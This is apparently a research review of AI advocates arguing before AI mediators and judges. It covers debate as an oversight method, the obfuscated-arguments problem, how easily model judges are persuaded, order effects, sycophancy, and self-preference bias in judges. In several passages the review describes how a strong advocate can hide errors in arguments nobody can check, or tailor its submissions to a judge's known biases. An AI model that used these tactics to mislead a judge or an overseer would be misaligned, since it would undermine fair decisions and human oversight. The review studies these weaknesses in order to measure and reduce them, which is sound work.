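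They also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system under supervision was 400 Elo points above the first supervisor in general ability, allowing for a chain of intermediate supervisors. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, compared with 9.4% to 13.5% for their other three tests. Even with debate, oversight would fail nearly half the time, and success would become less likely as the gap widened. These percentages are extrapolated from a model of how the ratings scale, so they are less certain than the measured ratings.

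A mediation service should use the strongest available model as the mediator. However, in Khan and colleagues' matches between unequal debaters, a stronger judge gave the more skilled debater a larger advantage, even though it chose correctly more often.

### When the advocate disagrees with its client

Two copies of the same model may not be equal advocates, even with equal time and evidence, because the model may find one client's position more convincing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. This experiment is separate from the group's 2026 comparison of human and model judges. The researchers asked each of four models for its view several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model was consistent.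 The models then debated each other, arguing both positions on each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the position they had favoured beforehand. This tendency helps the side that is right if the model's view of a dispute is usually correct. But if the model tends to side with homeowners over builders whatever the facts, it puts builders at a disadvantage even when both parties use the same model.

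The models also differed clearly in skill. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, while Gemini 2.0 Flash won well under half. But the judge chose the same position on a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing. Since each model argued both positions, questions on which the judge always chose the same position gave no model an advantage. All of o3's lead must have come from questions on which advocacy could change the verdict. In real disputes, a skill gap would probably also have no effect on many cases and a large effect on close ones.

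When debaters took turns, the one who spoke second won significantly more often in most pairings. A debater who speaks last can answer the other side without facing a reply. In the AI Arbitrator, the claimant files the final reply, which could give a builder claiming payment from a homeowner a small advantage.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare individual arguments written by the same model. GPT-5 rated arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant, even though the model won more debates when defending that view. A mediation service that measured writing quality could therefore conclude that a party was very well represented when the party's advocate was less persuasive than usual.

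Debaters may also adapt to the judge. In some sessions, the models read a description of the judge as someone who disagreed with them, then chose which position to defend. They often switched to the judge's side. An advocate in a dispute cannot change sides, but it could choose which of its client's arguments to emphasise based on what it expects the mediator to believe.

### AI advocates against expert humans

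Some parties will rely on a human advocate while their opponents use AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. On that evidence, a party who hires a skilled person to argue against an AI system may already be at a disadvantage.

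The audiences in that research were human. Khan and colleagues found that human and model judges rank debaters differently, so the gap could be larger or smaller before a model mediator. Raising donations is also a different task from proving what a contract required. A lawyer can strengthen the homeowner's case by asking the right question and discovering a missing document, but a contest of persuasion would not measure that skill.

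### Arguments too long to check

The main theoretical objection to debate is that a very capable advocate can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither the opponent nor the judge can find the error. The advocate does not need to know where the error is either. Barnes described this problem in a 2020 post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose the builder's advocate works out the cost of the drains in 100 steps, using measurements, labour rates and allowances for wet soil, and gets a total that is $4,000 too high. The homeowner's advocate is confident that the total is wrong because similar jobs cost less. The mediator asks it to identify the faulty step. If only one step is wrong and all 100 look equally plausible, a guess has a 99% chance of picking a sound step. If it does, the objection fails and the builder's case looks stronger than before.

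The mediator can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because an honest builder might also need 100 steps. It also can't conclude that an argument is sound just because no objection has succeeded. The halving strategy from the 64-day bill example fails against obfuscation too, because the homeowner's advocate can't practically tell which half is false.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a reply in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, and does not have to say which of them is false. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim, which the prover divides again. Eventually they reach a claim that the judge can check.

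In a simplified version of the drainage example, the homeowner's advocate gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 37%, so the mediator should doubt the total even though nobody has found a mistake. To defend its claim, the builder's advocate has to show that those estimates are substantially wrong, which is hard if it doesn't know where the error is.

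The protocol has a proof that an honest debater can win using about as much computing effort as its opponent, but the proof assumes stability. Roughly, this means that a true claim must have a supporting argument whose conclusion changes little when the estimates change slightly. The 100-step calculation is not stable. If the estimated chance that each step is right rises from 99% to 99.9%, the chance that all 100 are right rises from 37% to 90%, so an honest builder could lose because of differences too small for anyone to measure.

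A case is more stable when it rests on several independent proofs. Suppose the builder has an email, a signed change order and a record of part payment, any one of which, if genuine, would show that the homeowner approved the work. If each has a 90% chance of being genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine is 99.9%. Lowering each estimate to 85% reduces that only to 99.7%. Many private disputes lack such evidence, and the builder may have only one ambiguous email.

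The other condition is that both debaters use comparable computing effort. The proof removes a disadvantage that an honest debater would otherwise face against an equally powerful opponent, who can create a problem far more easily than the honest debater can solve it. It doesn't cover a homeowner whose free advocate faces one that the builder can afford to run for a hundred times as long.

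## Simulated legal disputes with stronger and weaker advocates

Debate experiments suggest that a strong advocate with the wrong answer can often beat a weak one with the right answer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested unequal advocates on real legal disputes, with a language model as the judge. This is the closest published test of what happens when two parties bring AI advocates of different quality to the same model.

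### Fifteen cases that divided real judges

Suttle and Lillis wanted hard legal questions, on which competent lawyers disagree, so they chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. They used five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. Each case summary had three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

Suttle and Lillis chose GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older GPT-4o as advocates to get a range of ability. Each advocate read the facts and the central legal question, then wrote the strongest argument it could for one party in up to 300 words. In half the runs, it also saw the arguments from the real case. The four advocates produced 1,200 arguments, with five drafts for each side of each case under each condition.

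For each trial, Suttle and Lillis drew a case at random and one argument for each party, always from two different advocates. The judge read the facts, the question and both arguments, reasoned step by step, and named the party that a court in that country should favour. Suttle and Lillis gave the same 1,200 combinations to 20 judges, making about 24,000 trials. The judges ranged from leading commercial models to small ones that anyone can download, and several were the same model set to do more or less reasoning.

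### Measuring persuadability

Each advocate was equally likely to represent either party, so luck aside, its clients had cases as good as its opponent's. If a judge took no notice of advocacy, each advocate would win about half its trials. *Persuadability* measures how far the results depart from half. For two advocates that meet in n trials and win m1 and m2 of them, it is

|m1 − m2| / 2n

If GPT-5.1 wins 75 of 100 trials against GPT-4o, persuadability is the difference in wins divided by twice the number of trials, or 50/200 = 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's win rate, 75%. The measure runs from 0, when the two advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. For a judge's overall score, Suttle and Lillis summed the differences for all six pairs of advocates and divided by twice the total number of trials.

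The score doesn't depend on which advocate is ahead, so it can't fall below zero, and chance makes an indifferent judge look slightly persuadable. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average, as if one advocate won 54% of the time, and about 0.08 in the most uneven of its six pairings. Small differences between judges with scores near zero therefore mean little.

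### How much the advocate mattered

All 20 judges favoured some advocates by more than chance can explain. Over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. (The upper figure is 71% in the paper's text, but 70% based on its table.) In each judge's most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro usually came out nearly even against each other.

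The table shows seven of the judges. The win rates come from trials in which the advocates had not seen the arguments from the real case, and the last two columns come from follow-up tests.

| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, all pairings | Stronger advocate wins, most uneven pairing | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Judge gives way to a lone opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the follow-ups) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
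| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 62% | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5.1 was the strongest advocate and also served as a judge. Judges from other companies favoured it too, so self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, can't be the main reason it won. More reasoning did not reliably make a judge harder to persuade. Larger commercial models were usually harder to persuade than smaller ones from the same company, with GPT-5-nano as the main exception.

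### Average and case-level cancellation

In its most uneven pairing, Claude Sonnet as judge found for the party with the stronger advocate 73% of the time and for the party with the weaker one 27% of the time. If the two advocates had swapped clients, the winner would have changed in at least 46% of these disputes. For DeepSeek-chat, the figure is nearly 80%. Each side of the original cases was equally likely to get the stronger advocate, so the advantage cancelled out on average, but it was still far from cancelling out in individual cases when the advocates were unequal.

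The results are much less informative about equal advocates. Suppose Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro each win half their trials against each other. This could happen because the judge ignores both of them, or because each happens to write the winning text in half the cases. Persuadability is zero either way, although in the second situation advocacy decides every case. Telling the two apart would require keeping the case and both advocates fixed, changing only the drafts, and counting how often the verdict changes. The bank of arguments has five drafts for each side, so this test is possible, but persuadability doesn't measure how often the verdict changes between drafts.

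Across trials with different advocates, Claude Sonnet significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, while Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on, did so in only seven. This is indirect evidence that better judges may keep the same view of most cases when the advocates change. However, each case had only about 40 trials, and a judge needed to choose the same party in just 27 of them for the result to be significant, so it could still rule for the other party a third of the time.

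### Judges that can't tell the arguments apart

The stronger advocate had the smallest advantage with GPT-5-nano as judge. A judge can get a low persuadability score either by holding to its own view of the case or by failing to recognise which argument is better, so the win rates alone don't show whether GPT-5-nano is the best judge in the table.

To distinguish these, Suttle and Lillis removed one advocate. Each judge first decided a case from the facts alone. Then, in a fresh prompt, it read the facts again with a single GPT-5.1 argument for the opposite result. Claude Sonnet changed its verdict 11% of the time and GPT-5-nano 82%. GPT-5-nano was apparently swayed by almost any argument, so when given two, it chose between them more or less arbitrarily. This is a worse fault in a mediator than favouring the better advocate, yet it produces a better score. DeepSeek-chat was also easily swayed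 by a single argument, but when given two, it could identify the stronger one and usually followed it.

Suttle and Lillis also presented the lone argument as a reply to the judge's decision in a continuing conversation. Claude Sonnet then changed its verdict 55% of the time, up from 11%. They attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict slightly less often, 11% of the time instead of 17%. A mediator that announces a provisional view and then hears from one party at a time might therefore be much easier to sway than one that reads both submissions together.

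### The order of the parties

An *order effect* is a change in the decision caused only by which side's text comes first. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Between 11% and 58% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. The highest rate, GPT-5-nano's 58%, is close to the 50% expected from a judge that picks at random.

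In the published figures, seven of the 20 judges had a significant lean based on reading order. Five favoured the party they read second and two the party they read first. If a service always put the claimant's text first, such a lean would help the same side, claimants or respondents, in every dispute.

A verdict can change after the order is reversed simply because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the cases without any arguments, 92% of its answers matched its most common answer for that case. Depending on how the other 8% were spread, two identical runs would disagree between 8% and 15% of the time. After the reversal, 11% of its verdicts changed, which is within that range and so isn't clear evidence of an order effect. For Claude Sonnet, the same calculation gives 3% to 6%, well below the 18% that changed, so order probably did matter.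 Suttle and Lillis conclude that reversing the order had a larger effect than ordinary instability for almost all their judges, but this is less convincing for the steadiest ones.

A better test repeats the same prompt as a control. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran this test on four small open models that compared pairs of AI-written answers. Repeating 100 comparisons in the same order changed none of the verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) reports a similar gap for models that judge edited images. One of them reversed 60.9% of its verdicts after a swap and 10.5% after an identical repeat.

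*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, and found that more accurate judges were less sensitive to the order of the options. Reversing the order changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and still changed between 11.7% and 14.7% from models made by the company MiniMax.

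Asking the same judge several times helped little because it tended to repeat its errors. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% of the time when the majority of five votes decided.

### Judging both orders

A mediator can check for order effects by reading the case twice, once with each party first. If it picks the same winner both times, the service keeps the verdict. If it doesn't, the service can declare a tie, ask for more evidence or send the case to a person. When the mediator sets a sum, the service can average the two figures, which removes any constant bias towards the first or second position. For example, if the mediator finds that a homeowner owes her builder $12,000 when the builder's submission comes first and $10,000 when hers does, the award is $11,000.

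Disagreement between the two readings is also a sign that the verdict is less reliable. In Shaik and colleagues' comparisons, the first verdict was right 60–69% of the time when swapping the order made no difference. When swapping did make a difference, it was right 47–51% of the time, which is about the same as guessing.

The second reading doubles the number of judgments. Shaik and colleagues tried to avoid the extra judgments by training a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity during the first reading, whether the verdict would change. Given one pair whose verdict changed and one whose verdict didn't, the classifier gave the first a higher risk score 62–85% of the time, depending on the judge. A service could use this method only if it had access to the model's internal activity, which customers of most commercial models don't have.

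*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* notes that keeping only the consistent verdicts "filters rather than resolves" the instability. Somebody still has to decide the removed cases. In the legal experiment, the filter would remove 18% of Claude Sonnet's verdicts in disputes between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. Each advocate wins one of the two readings in those cases, so removing them would raise the stronger advocate's share of wins from 73% to about 78%.

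Judging the submissions in both orders therefore does not correct for the skill gap, because the more persuasive submission is more persuasive in either order. It also leaves other biases in place, such as a preference for longer texts. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), which studied how the order of scoring criteria affects judge models, notes that removing position bias does not necessarily bring scores closer to human ratings.

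### Legal content and presentation

Suttle and Lillis tried in several ways to find out whether the stronger advocates won by raising better legal points or through presentation.

The researchers expected the arguments from the real case to help weaker advocates catch up, since professional lawyers had written them and they had persuaded at least some of the appeal judges. Of the 20 judges in the simulations, 14 were less persuadable overall when the advocates had seen those arguments, but the changes were small and none was statistically significant.

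GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each also argued against a copy of itself, with only one side seeing the real arguments. Across four judges, the side that had seen them won more often in all eight contests, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if the weaker model had been missing good points. Legal content therefore makes some difference, but seems to explain only a small part of the gap between advocates. A weak advocate may also use a good argument poorly even after reading it, so the rest of the gap isn't necessarily due to style.

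Suttle and Lillis also compared cases from the three countries. Models generally know more US law than Irish law, so they reasoned that a judge responding to legal substance should be easier to persuade in US cases. The judges were easier to persuade in US cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. But there were only five cases from each country, so the difference could come from the particular cases.

Two law graduates then read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more often than chance. Both preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the model judges did. But the model judges consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, while one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other Claude Sonnet. Suttle and Lillis infer that the model judges respond to some features that the graduates did not think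 important. That is plausible, but the judgments of two graduates who often disagreed are weak evidence of legal quality.

GPT-5.1 relied mainly on the wording of the law in 35% of its submissions and on the law's purpose in 36%, while GPT-4o relied mainly on wording in 14% and on purpose in 66%. Submissions that relied mainly on wording did best with most judges. Advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, which would make purpose look like a worse strategy than it is. But both advocates argued both sides of the same cases, so their different choices could help explain GPT-5.1's success.

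The number of arguments also affected judges differently. All four Qwen judges significantly favoured the submission with more separate arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one with fewer. If the judge model were known in advance, an advocate could adjust the number of arguments to suit it, without any new information about the dispute.

### How the experiment differs from a real dispute

Because the cases divided real judges, they have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether better advocacy made decisions more accurate. Agreement with the real court wouldn't show this either. Claude Sonnet favoured the actual winner in only six of the 13 cases in which it clearly leaned towards one party. Suttle and Lillis chose hard cases because persuasion matters most in them. A mediation service would also receive easier disputes, in which a better advocate should change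 fewer results.

Other features of the experiment probably made the advocates more equal than they would be in practice. They all worked from the same neutral summary, so none could withhold a site diary or overlook an email. Their instructions told them to be honest and faithful to the facts. They could not rehearse in front of the judge, and there was no best-of-N selection. But they also could not reply to each other, and a reply might have exposed a weak argument that sounded good.

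The size of the gap also depends on which advocates Suttle and Lillis chose. The widest gap is roughly that between a leading model from 2024 and one from late 2025. A homeowner using an outdated free model might face a similar gap, but two parties who bought current models from different companies might be as evenly matched as Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro.

*The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench* (Johnson, Bilgin and Licato, 2026) tested AI advocates on contract questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks with known answers. It compared a two-round debate between the advocates with the same debate followed by a judge model's decision. Adding the judge improved accuracy in all three setups. Each setup used a single model for both advocates and the judge, so the experiment supports having a judge when the advocates are evenly matched, but it can't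 show whether a stronger advocate would mislead the judge.

### How persuadable a judge should be

Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge should be persuadable, but not unduly so. The right to a hearing means little if nothing a party says can change the decision, but a judge who always follows the better advocate has given up independent judgement. They don't propose a correct figure for persuadability. In their view, how much influence is excessive is a political question about what people expect from a justice system, especially in how it treats those less able to argue their case.

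*Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) raises the concern that an excessively persuadable model gives a structural advantage to parties who can afford the best advocates, human or AI. Suttle adds that nobody knows whether these models are more or less persuadable than human judges, because finding out would require experiments on judges. Records of randomly assigned public defenders show that outcomes in human courts also depend partly on the lawyer. Advocates' win rates before model judges are therefore not enough to show that replacing a human judge with a model would make advocacy matter more.

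According to Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle and Lillis want anyone who evaluates a legal decision tool to measure and disclose how persuadable it is. A single number would not be enough, since GPT-5-nano would look excellent by that measure. A useful disclosure would also have to name the advocates in the test and report what happens when the order is reversed and when the judge hears only one side. It could go out of date quickly, since Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the researchers had finished their follow-up tests.

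### Simulations with damages and settlements

In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated Chinese civil trials. Suttle and Lillis's judges only had to name a winner, but here a model judge also allocated liability and set sums of money. In the main set-up, the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, played both the plaintiff and the defendant, who presented evidence and debated. Another model, Kimi K2.5, then scored each judgment by how closely it matched the real court's.

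The AI judges' decisions were closer to the real judgments when they heard the parties than when they worked from a statement of facts. Across 100 cases, the average score rose from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi K2.5 as the judge, from 4.68 to 5.03 with DeepSeek, and from 4.98 to 5.31 with GLM. The clearest improvements were in deciding who was liable and for what. Kimi K2.5's score on sums of money hardly changed, rising from 4.45 to 4.47.

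In a smaller set of 30 cases, the researchers strengthened one party by changing its instructions, or changed other parts of the trial.

| Condition | Overall match with real judgments | Match on sums of money |
|---|---|---|
| Standard trial | 5.47 | 4.73 |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 | 4.90 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 | 4.27 |
| Evidence in a different order | 5.09 | 4.20 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a clearer plaintiff helps the judge by setting out the claims and remedies the judge must decide. Alternatively, plaintiffs may have won most of the real cases, in which case anything that favoured plaintiffs would bring the simulated judgments closer to the real ones. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because they measure how well the judgments match, not whether the award went up or down. The sample is also small, and Kimi K2.5 both wrote the judgments and scored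 them.

The simulation also depended on summaries of the earlier stages of the trial. When a weaker model wrote them, the overall score fell from 5.47 to 5.07 or 5.00, depending on which weaker model was used. The AI Arbitrator also works from summaries, so errors in them could affect its awards even if both advocates are good. The parties' chance to check the summaries is therefore a valuable safeguard.

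Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated mediation itself. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 330 real Chinese disputes. A model mediator proposed a solution, discussed it with AI-played parties for up to five rounds, and then gave a final version. The mediation succeeded only if every party accepted.

When the parties had no particular instructions, 82% of mediations succeeded. Success fell to 29% when one party was told to compete, meaning to pursue its own interests with little regard for the other side's. It fell to 11% when all the parties competed, so a second aggressive party didn't offset the first. A mediator can't impose an award, so hard advocacy on both sides may leave the parties with no settlement. The instructions to compete probably made refusals more likely by design, and real clients can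 overrule an advocate that wants to reject a good offer. The experiment measured whether parties accepted a settlement, not its terms, so it doesn't show whether competing won a party more money in the disputes that settled.

No published experiment appears to have given a model mediator two submissions from AI advocates of different strength and measured how much its proposed settlement changed. Suttle and Lillis's design could be adapted to do this by asking for a sum instead of a winner. If the mediator proposed $12,000 when the builder had the stronger advocate and $9,000 when the homeowner did, exchanging the advocates would have changed the proposal by $3,000. Repeating the test with new drafts from the same two advocates would show how much the proposed sum varies by chance.

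## Tests of judge models' preferences for certain writing

Suttle and Lillis's model judges seemed to respond partly to features of the writing that two law graduates did not think important. Whether such a preference harms anyone depends on who can satisfy it. Both advocates can supply long submissions, a confident tone or tidy headings, but if a judge favors text from its own model family (related models from one developer), only a party using that family gains.

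### A bonus for both sides and a bonus for one

Suppose an AI mediator scores each submission out of 100. The builder's submission deserves 70 on substance alone, and the homeowner's deserves 66. The mediator also adds 6 points for a tidy layout and 6 for text written by a model from its own family.

| Situation | Builder | Homeowner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither submission gets a bonus | 70 | 66 | Builder by 4 |
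| Only the homeowner's is tidy | 70 | 72 | Homeowner by 2 |
| Both are tidy | 76 | 72 | Builder by 4 |
| Both are tidy, and the homeowner's advocate is from the mediator's family | 76 | 78 | Homeowner by 2 |

When both submissions are tidy, their bonuses are the same size, so they cancel in this case as well as on average. In the last row, the builder already has the full bonus for layout, and the homeowner's advocate can copy any other feature the mediator favors. The builder can win only by improving the substance of his case or by switching to an advocate from the mediator's model family.

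A family bonus can be unfair without making decisions much less accurate. In the noise model at the start of this report, the rightful side wins 76% of the time with equal advocates. If builders always received a family bonus of 0.5, they would win 61% of cases instead of 50%, but accuracy would fall only to 75%. The bonus helps builders who are right as well as those who are wrong, so a test of accuracy alone could miss it.

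The effects of shared preferences cancel out fully only if both advocates know about those preferences. Judge models differ in what they prefer, as Suttle and Lillis found with the number of arguments, so a party that knows which model will decide has an advantage until its opponent finds out too.

### Length and style

Early judge models often gave longer answers higher marks. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises research from 2023 and 2024 in which judge models did this even when the extra text did not help, and GPT-4 preferred long answers even when they were wrong. Other researchers argued that long answers won mainly because they contained more information. In a dispute, a party with more evidence may also need more words.

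*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found much less length bias than earlier measurements had, in a test of 21 judges. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, had the largest value, 0.010, and 17 judges were below 0.005. But the test used one set of instructions and one way of measuring differences in length, and the paper warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere.

Soumik (2026) got more varied results from five judge models in *Judging the Judges*. Most preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete, with accuracies of 88–100%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalised answers lengthened with filler, while other judges still favoured them.

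Stronger judges don't show a consistent pattern. The bias was tiny for every judge in the first study, and in the second it depended on the particular model. On these results, an advocate has little reason to pad a submission for a good current judge. The studies provide little evidence about the effects of confident tone or tidy layout.

Model judges may also rely too heavily on features that are easy to count. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges rated how verbose other models were. Their ratings correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This result doesn't show whether judges reward verbosity. According to the paper, combining several judges does not remove a bias they all share.

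### Separating self-preference from quality

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) distinguishes self-preference from self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own outputs from other text. A model can favour its own text without recognising it, but self-preference and self-recognition were correlated in the paper's tests on news summaries.

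A model that writes better summaries than its rivals should prefer its own, so a high rate of self-preference does not prove bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated cases in which the judge's own answer was better from those in which it was worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was justified. Stronger models gave wrong answers less often, but when they did, they favoured those answers more strongly than weaker models favoured theirs.

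Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, also found that a judge that gets a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the alternatives. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was inferior and replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from another model. If the judge chooses the two inferior answers equally often, it is failing to recognise the better answer rather than favouring its own.

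Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. In a repeat of the 2024 summary experiments, the effect reversed. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than it chose other models' inferior summaries.

Some larger models were still biased. On a general-knowledge exam, Llama 3.3-70B chose its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. That result comes from only 58 questions, but several Qwen models also showed a clear bias on more than one task.

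### Preference for the same family

Parties to a dispute are more likely to use a model related to the mediator than exactly the same model. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of families' answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

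Awuni and colleagues tested whether judge models favor their own family's writing by having different judges assess the same answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from their own family's judge than from the other three judges, and controlling for blind human verdicts did not reduce the effect. Comparing how often each judge chose its own family's answers with how often it chose the others' was misleading because the families' answers differed in quality. By that measure, Qwen, which wrote the strongest answers, seemed biased by 16 points, while Yi, which wrote the weakest, seemed unbiased. When the answers were held fixed, both families' answers got 7.6 points more support from their own judge.

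The average gain was 6.7 points relative to the other three judges, which sometimes had their own family's answer in the comparison. If every judge gives its own family the same bonus, the advantage over a neutral judge is about 5 points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 55%. A more consistent judge might have a larger bias. These judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the order changed, and Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as a tie, which hides any family preference in that pair.

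Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to a judge in text from its own model family as in other text. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although this does not prove that predictability caused the effect.

### Explicit criteria

A mediator could try to avoid these preferences by answering specific questions, such as whether the homeowner approved the work, instead of choosing the better submission. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested a similar approach with 12 judge models. The judges decided whether an answer met each criterion on a list. For two of the three sets of tasks, a computer could check whether those decisions were correct.

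This produced much less self-preference than asking which of two answers was better, but did not eliminate it. On programming tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. The ratio was so high partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes, judging 97% of criteria correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and the largest Qwen model showed no such bias.

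On medical advice, where the criteria were more subjective, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than expected from a panel's scores and GPT-5's usual strictness. The Llama judges showed no clear self-preference on these answers. Criteria about communication were more prone to self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

More capable judges therefore don't reliably show less self-preference. Asking judges to reason for longer doesn't reliably reduce it either. Longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference in the 2025 study, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results, and Pombal and colleagues found no reduction on instruction-following tasks.

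### CVs written and screened by AI

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied a setting closer to a dispute, in which AI may both write an applicant's CV and screen it. For each of 2,245 CVs written by people before AI writing tools became common, several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the CV, within a set range of lengths. The screening model then compared two unlabelled summaries of the same person and chose the one it rated stronger.

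After controls for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the CV, the larger models' bias towards their own summaries over human ones ranged from 67% to 82%. Bias here is the rate at which a model chose its own summary minus the rate at which it chose the human one, so a bias of 82% means it chose its own 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

The bias between models was much weaker. DeepSeek-V3's bias toward its own summaries fell from 72% against human writers to 15.5% against Llama 3.3-70B and 12% against GPT-4o, which means it chose its own summary over the other model's about 56–58% of the time. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference. When Xu and colleagues used human verdicts to control for quality, none of the biases between models was statistically significant, though the estimates were imprecise, with one ranging from −22%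 to +47%.

Much of the bias against human writers may therefore be a preference for AI-written prose in general, which would favor neither side when both use AI advocates. A test of this would also need the judges to compare human summaries with those of other models. Either way, a homeowner who writes her own submission would face the larger bias.

In hiring simulations by Xu and colleagues, applicants who used the screening model to write their summaries were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. That gives each applicant a strong reason to use the model. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, had earlier found that rivals who optimise content for a language model face a prisoner's dilemma that makes the model's output worse for everyone. Xu and colleagues warn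 that applicants' writing could converge on the dominant model's style, but they did not test whether screening gets worse when everyone uses the same model.

### A judge from a third family

If the mediator comes from a family that neither party uses, neither gets the own-family bonus, and the builder in the scoring example would again win by 4. None of these studies directly tests this remedy, and a third-family judge may not be neutral. GPT-4o's preference for DeepSeek's summaries shows that a judge can favour another company's model, and Soumik also found preferences that did not match the judge's own family. Pombal and colleagues note that models from different companies may be related because they share training data or were trained on each other's outputs.

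The service also needs to know which models the parties used. It can reasonably ask them, but it should keep the answers from the mediator. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models score selections instead of generated prose, so that writing style could not affect the result. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the labels is easy, but it does not change the style of a written submission.

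Xu and colleagues also told judges to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary. Bias against human writers fell from 79% to 30% for Llama, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek.

### A panel of different models

Averaging scores across a panel of mediators reduces the effect of one mediator's preference for its own model family. If only one of three mediators gives the homeowner's advocate 6 extra points, the average rises by 2 and the builder still wins. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it, without lowering accuracy. Including good judges mattered more than including different families.

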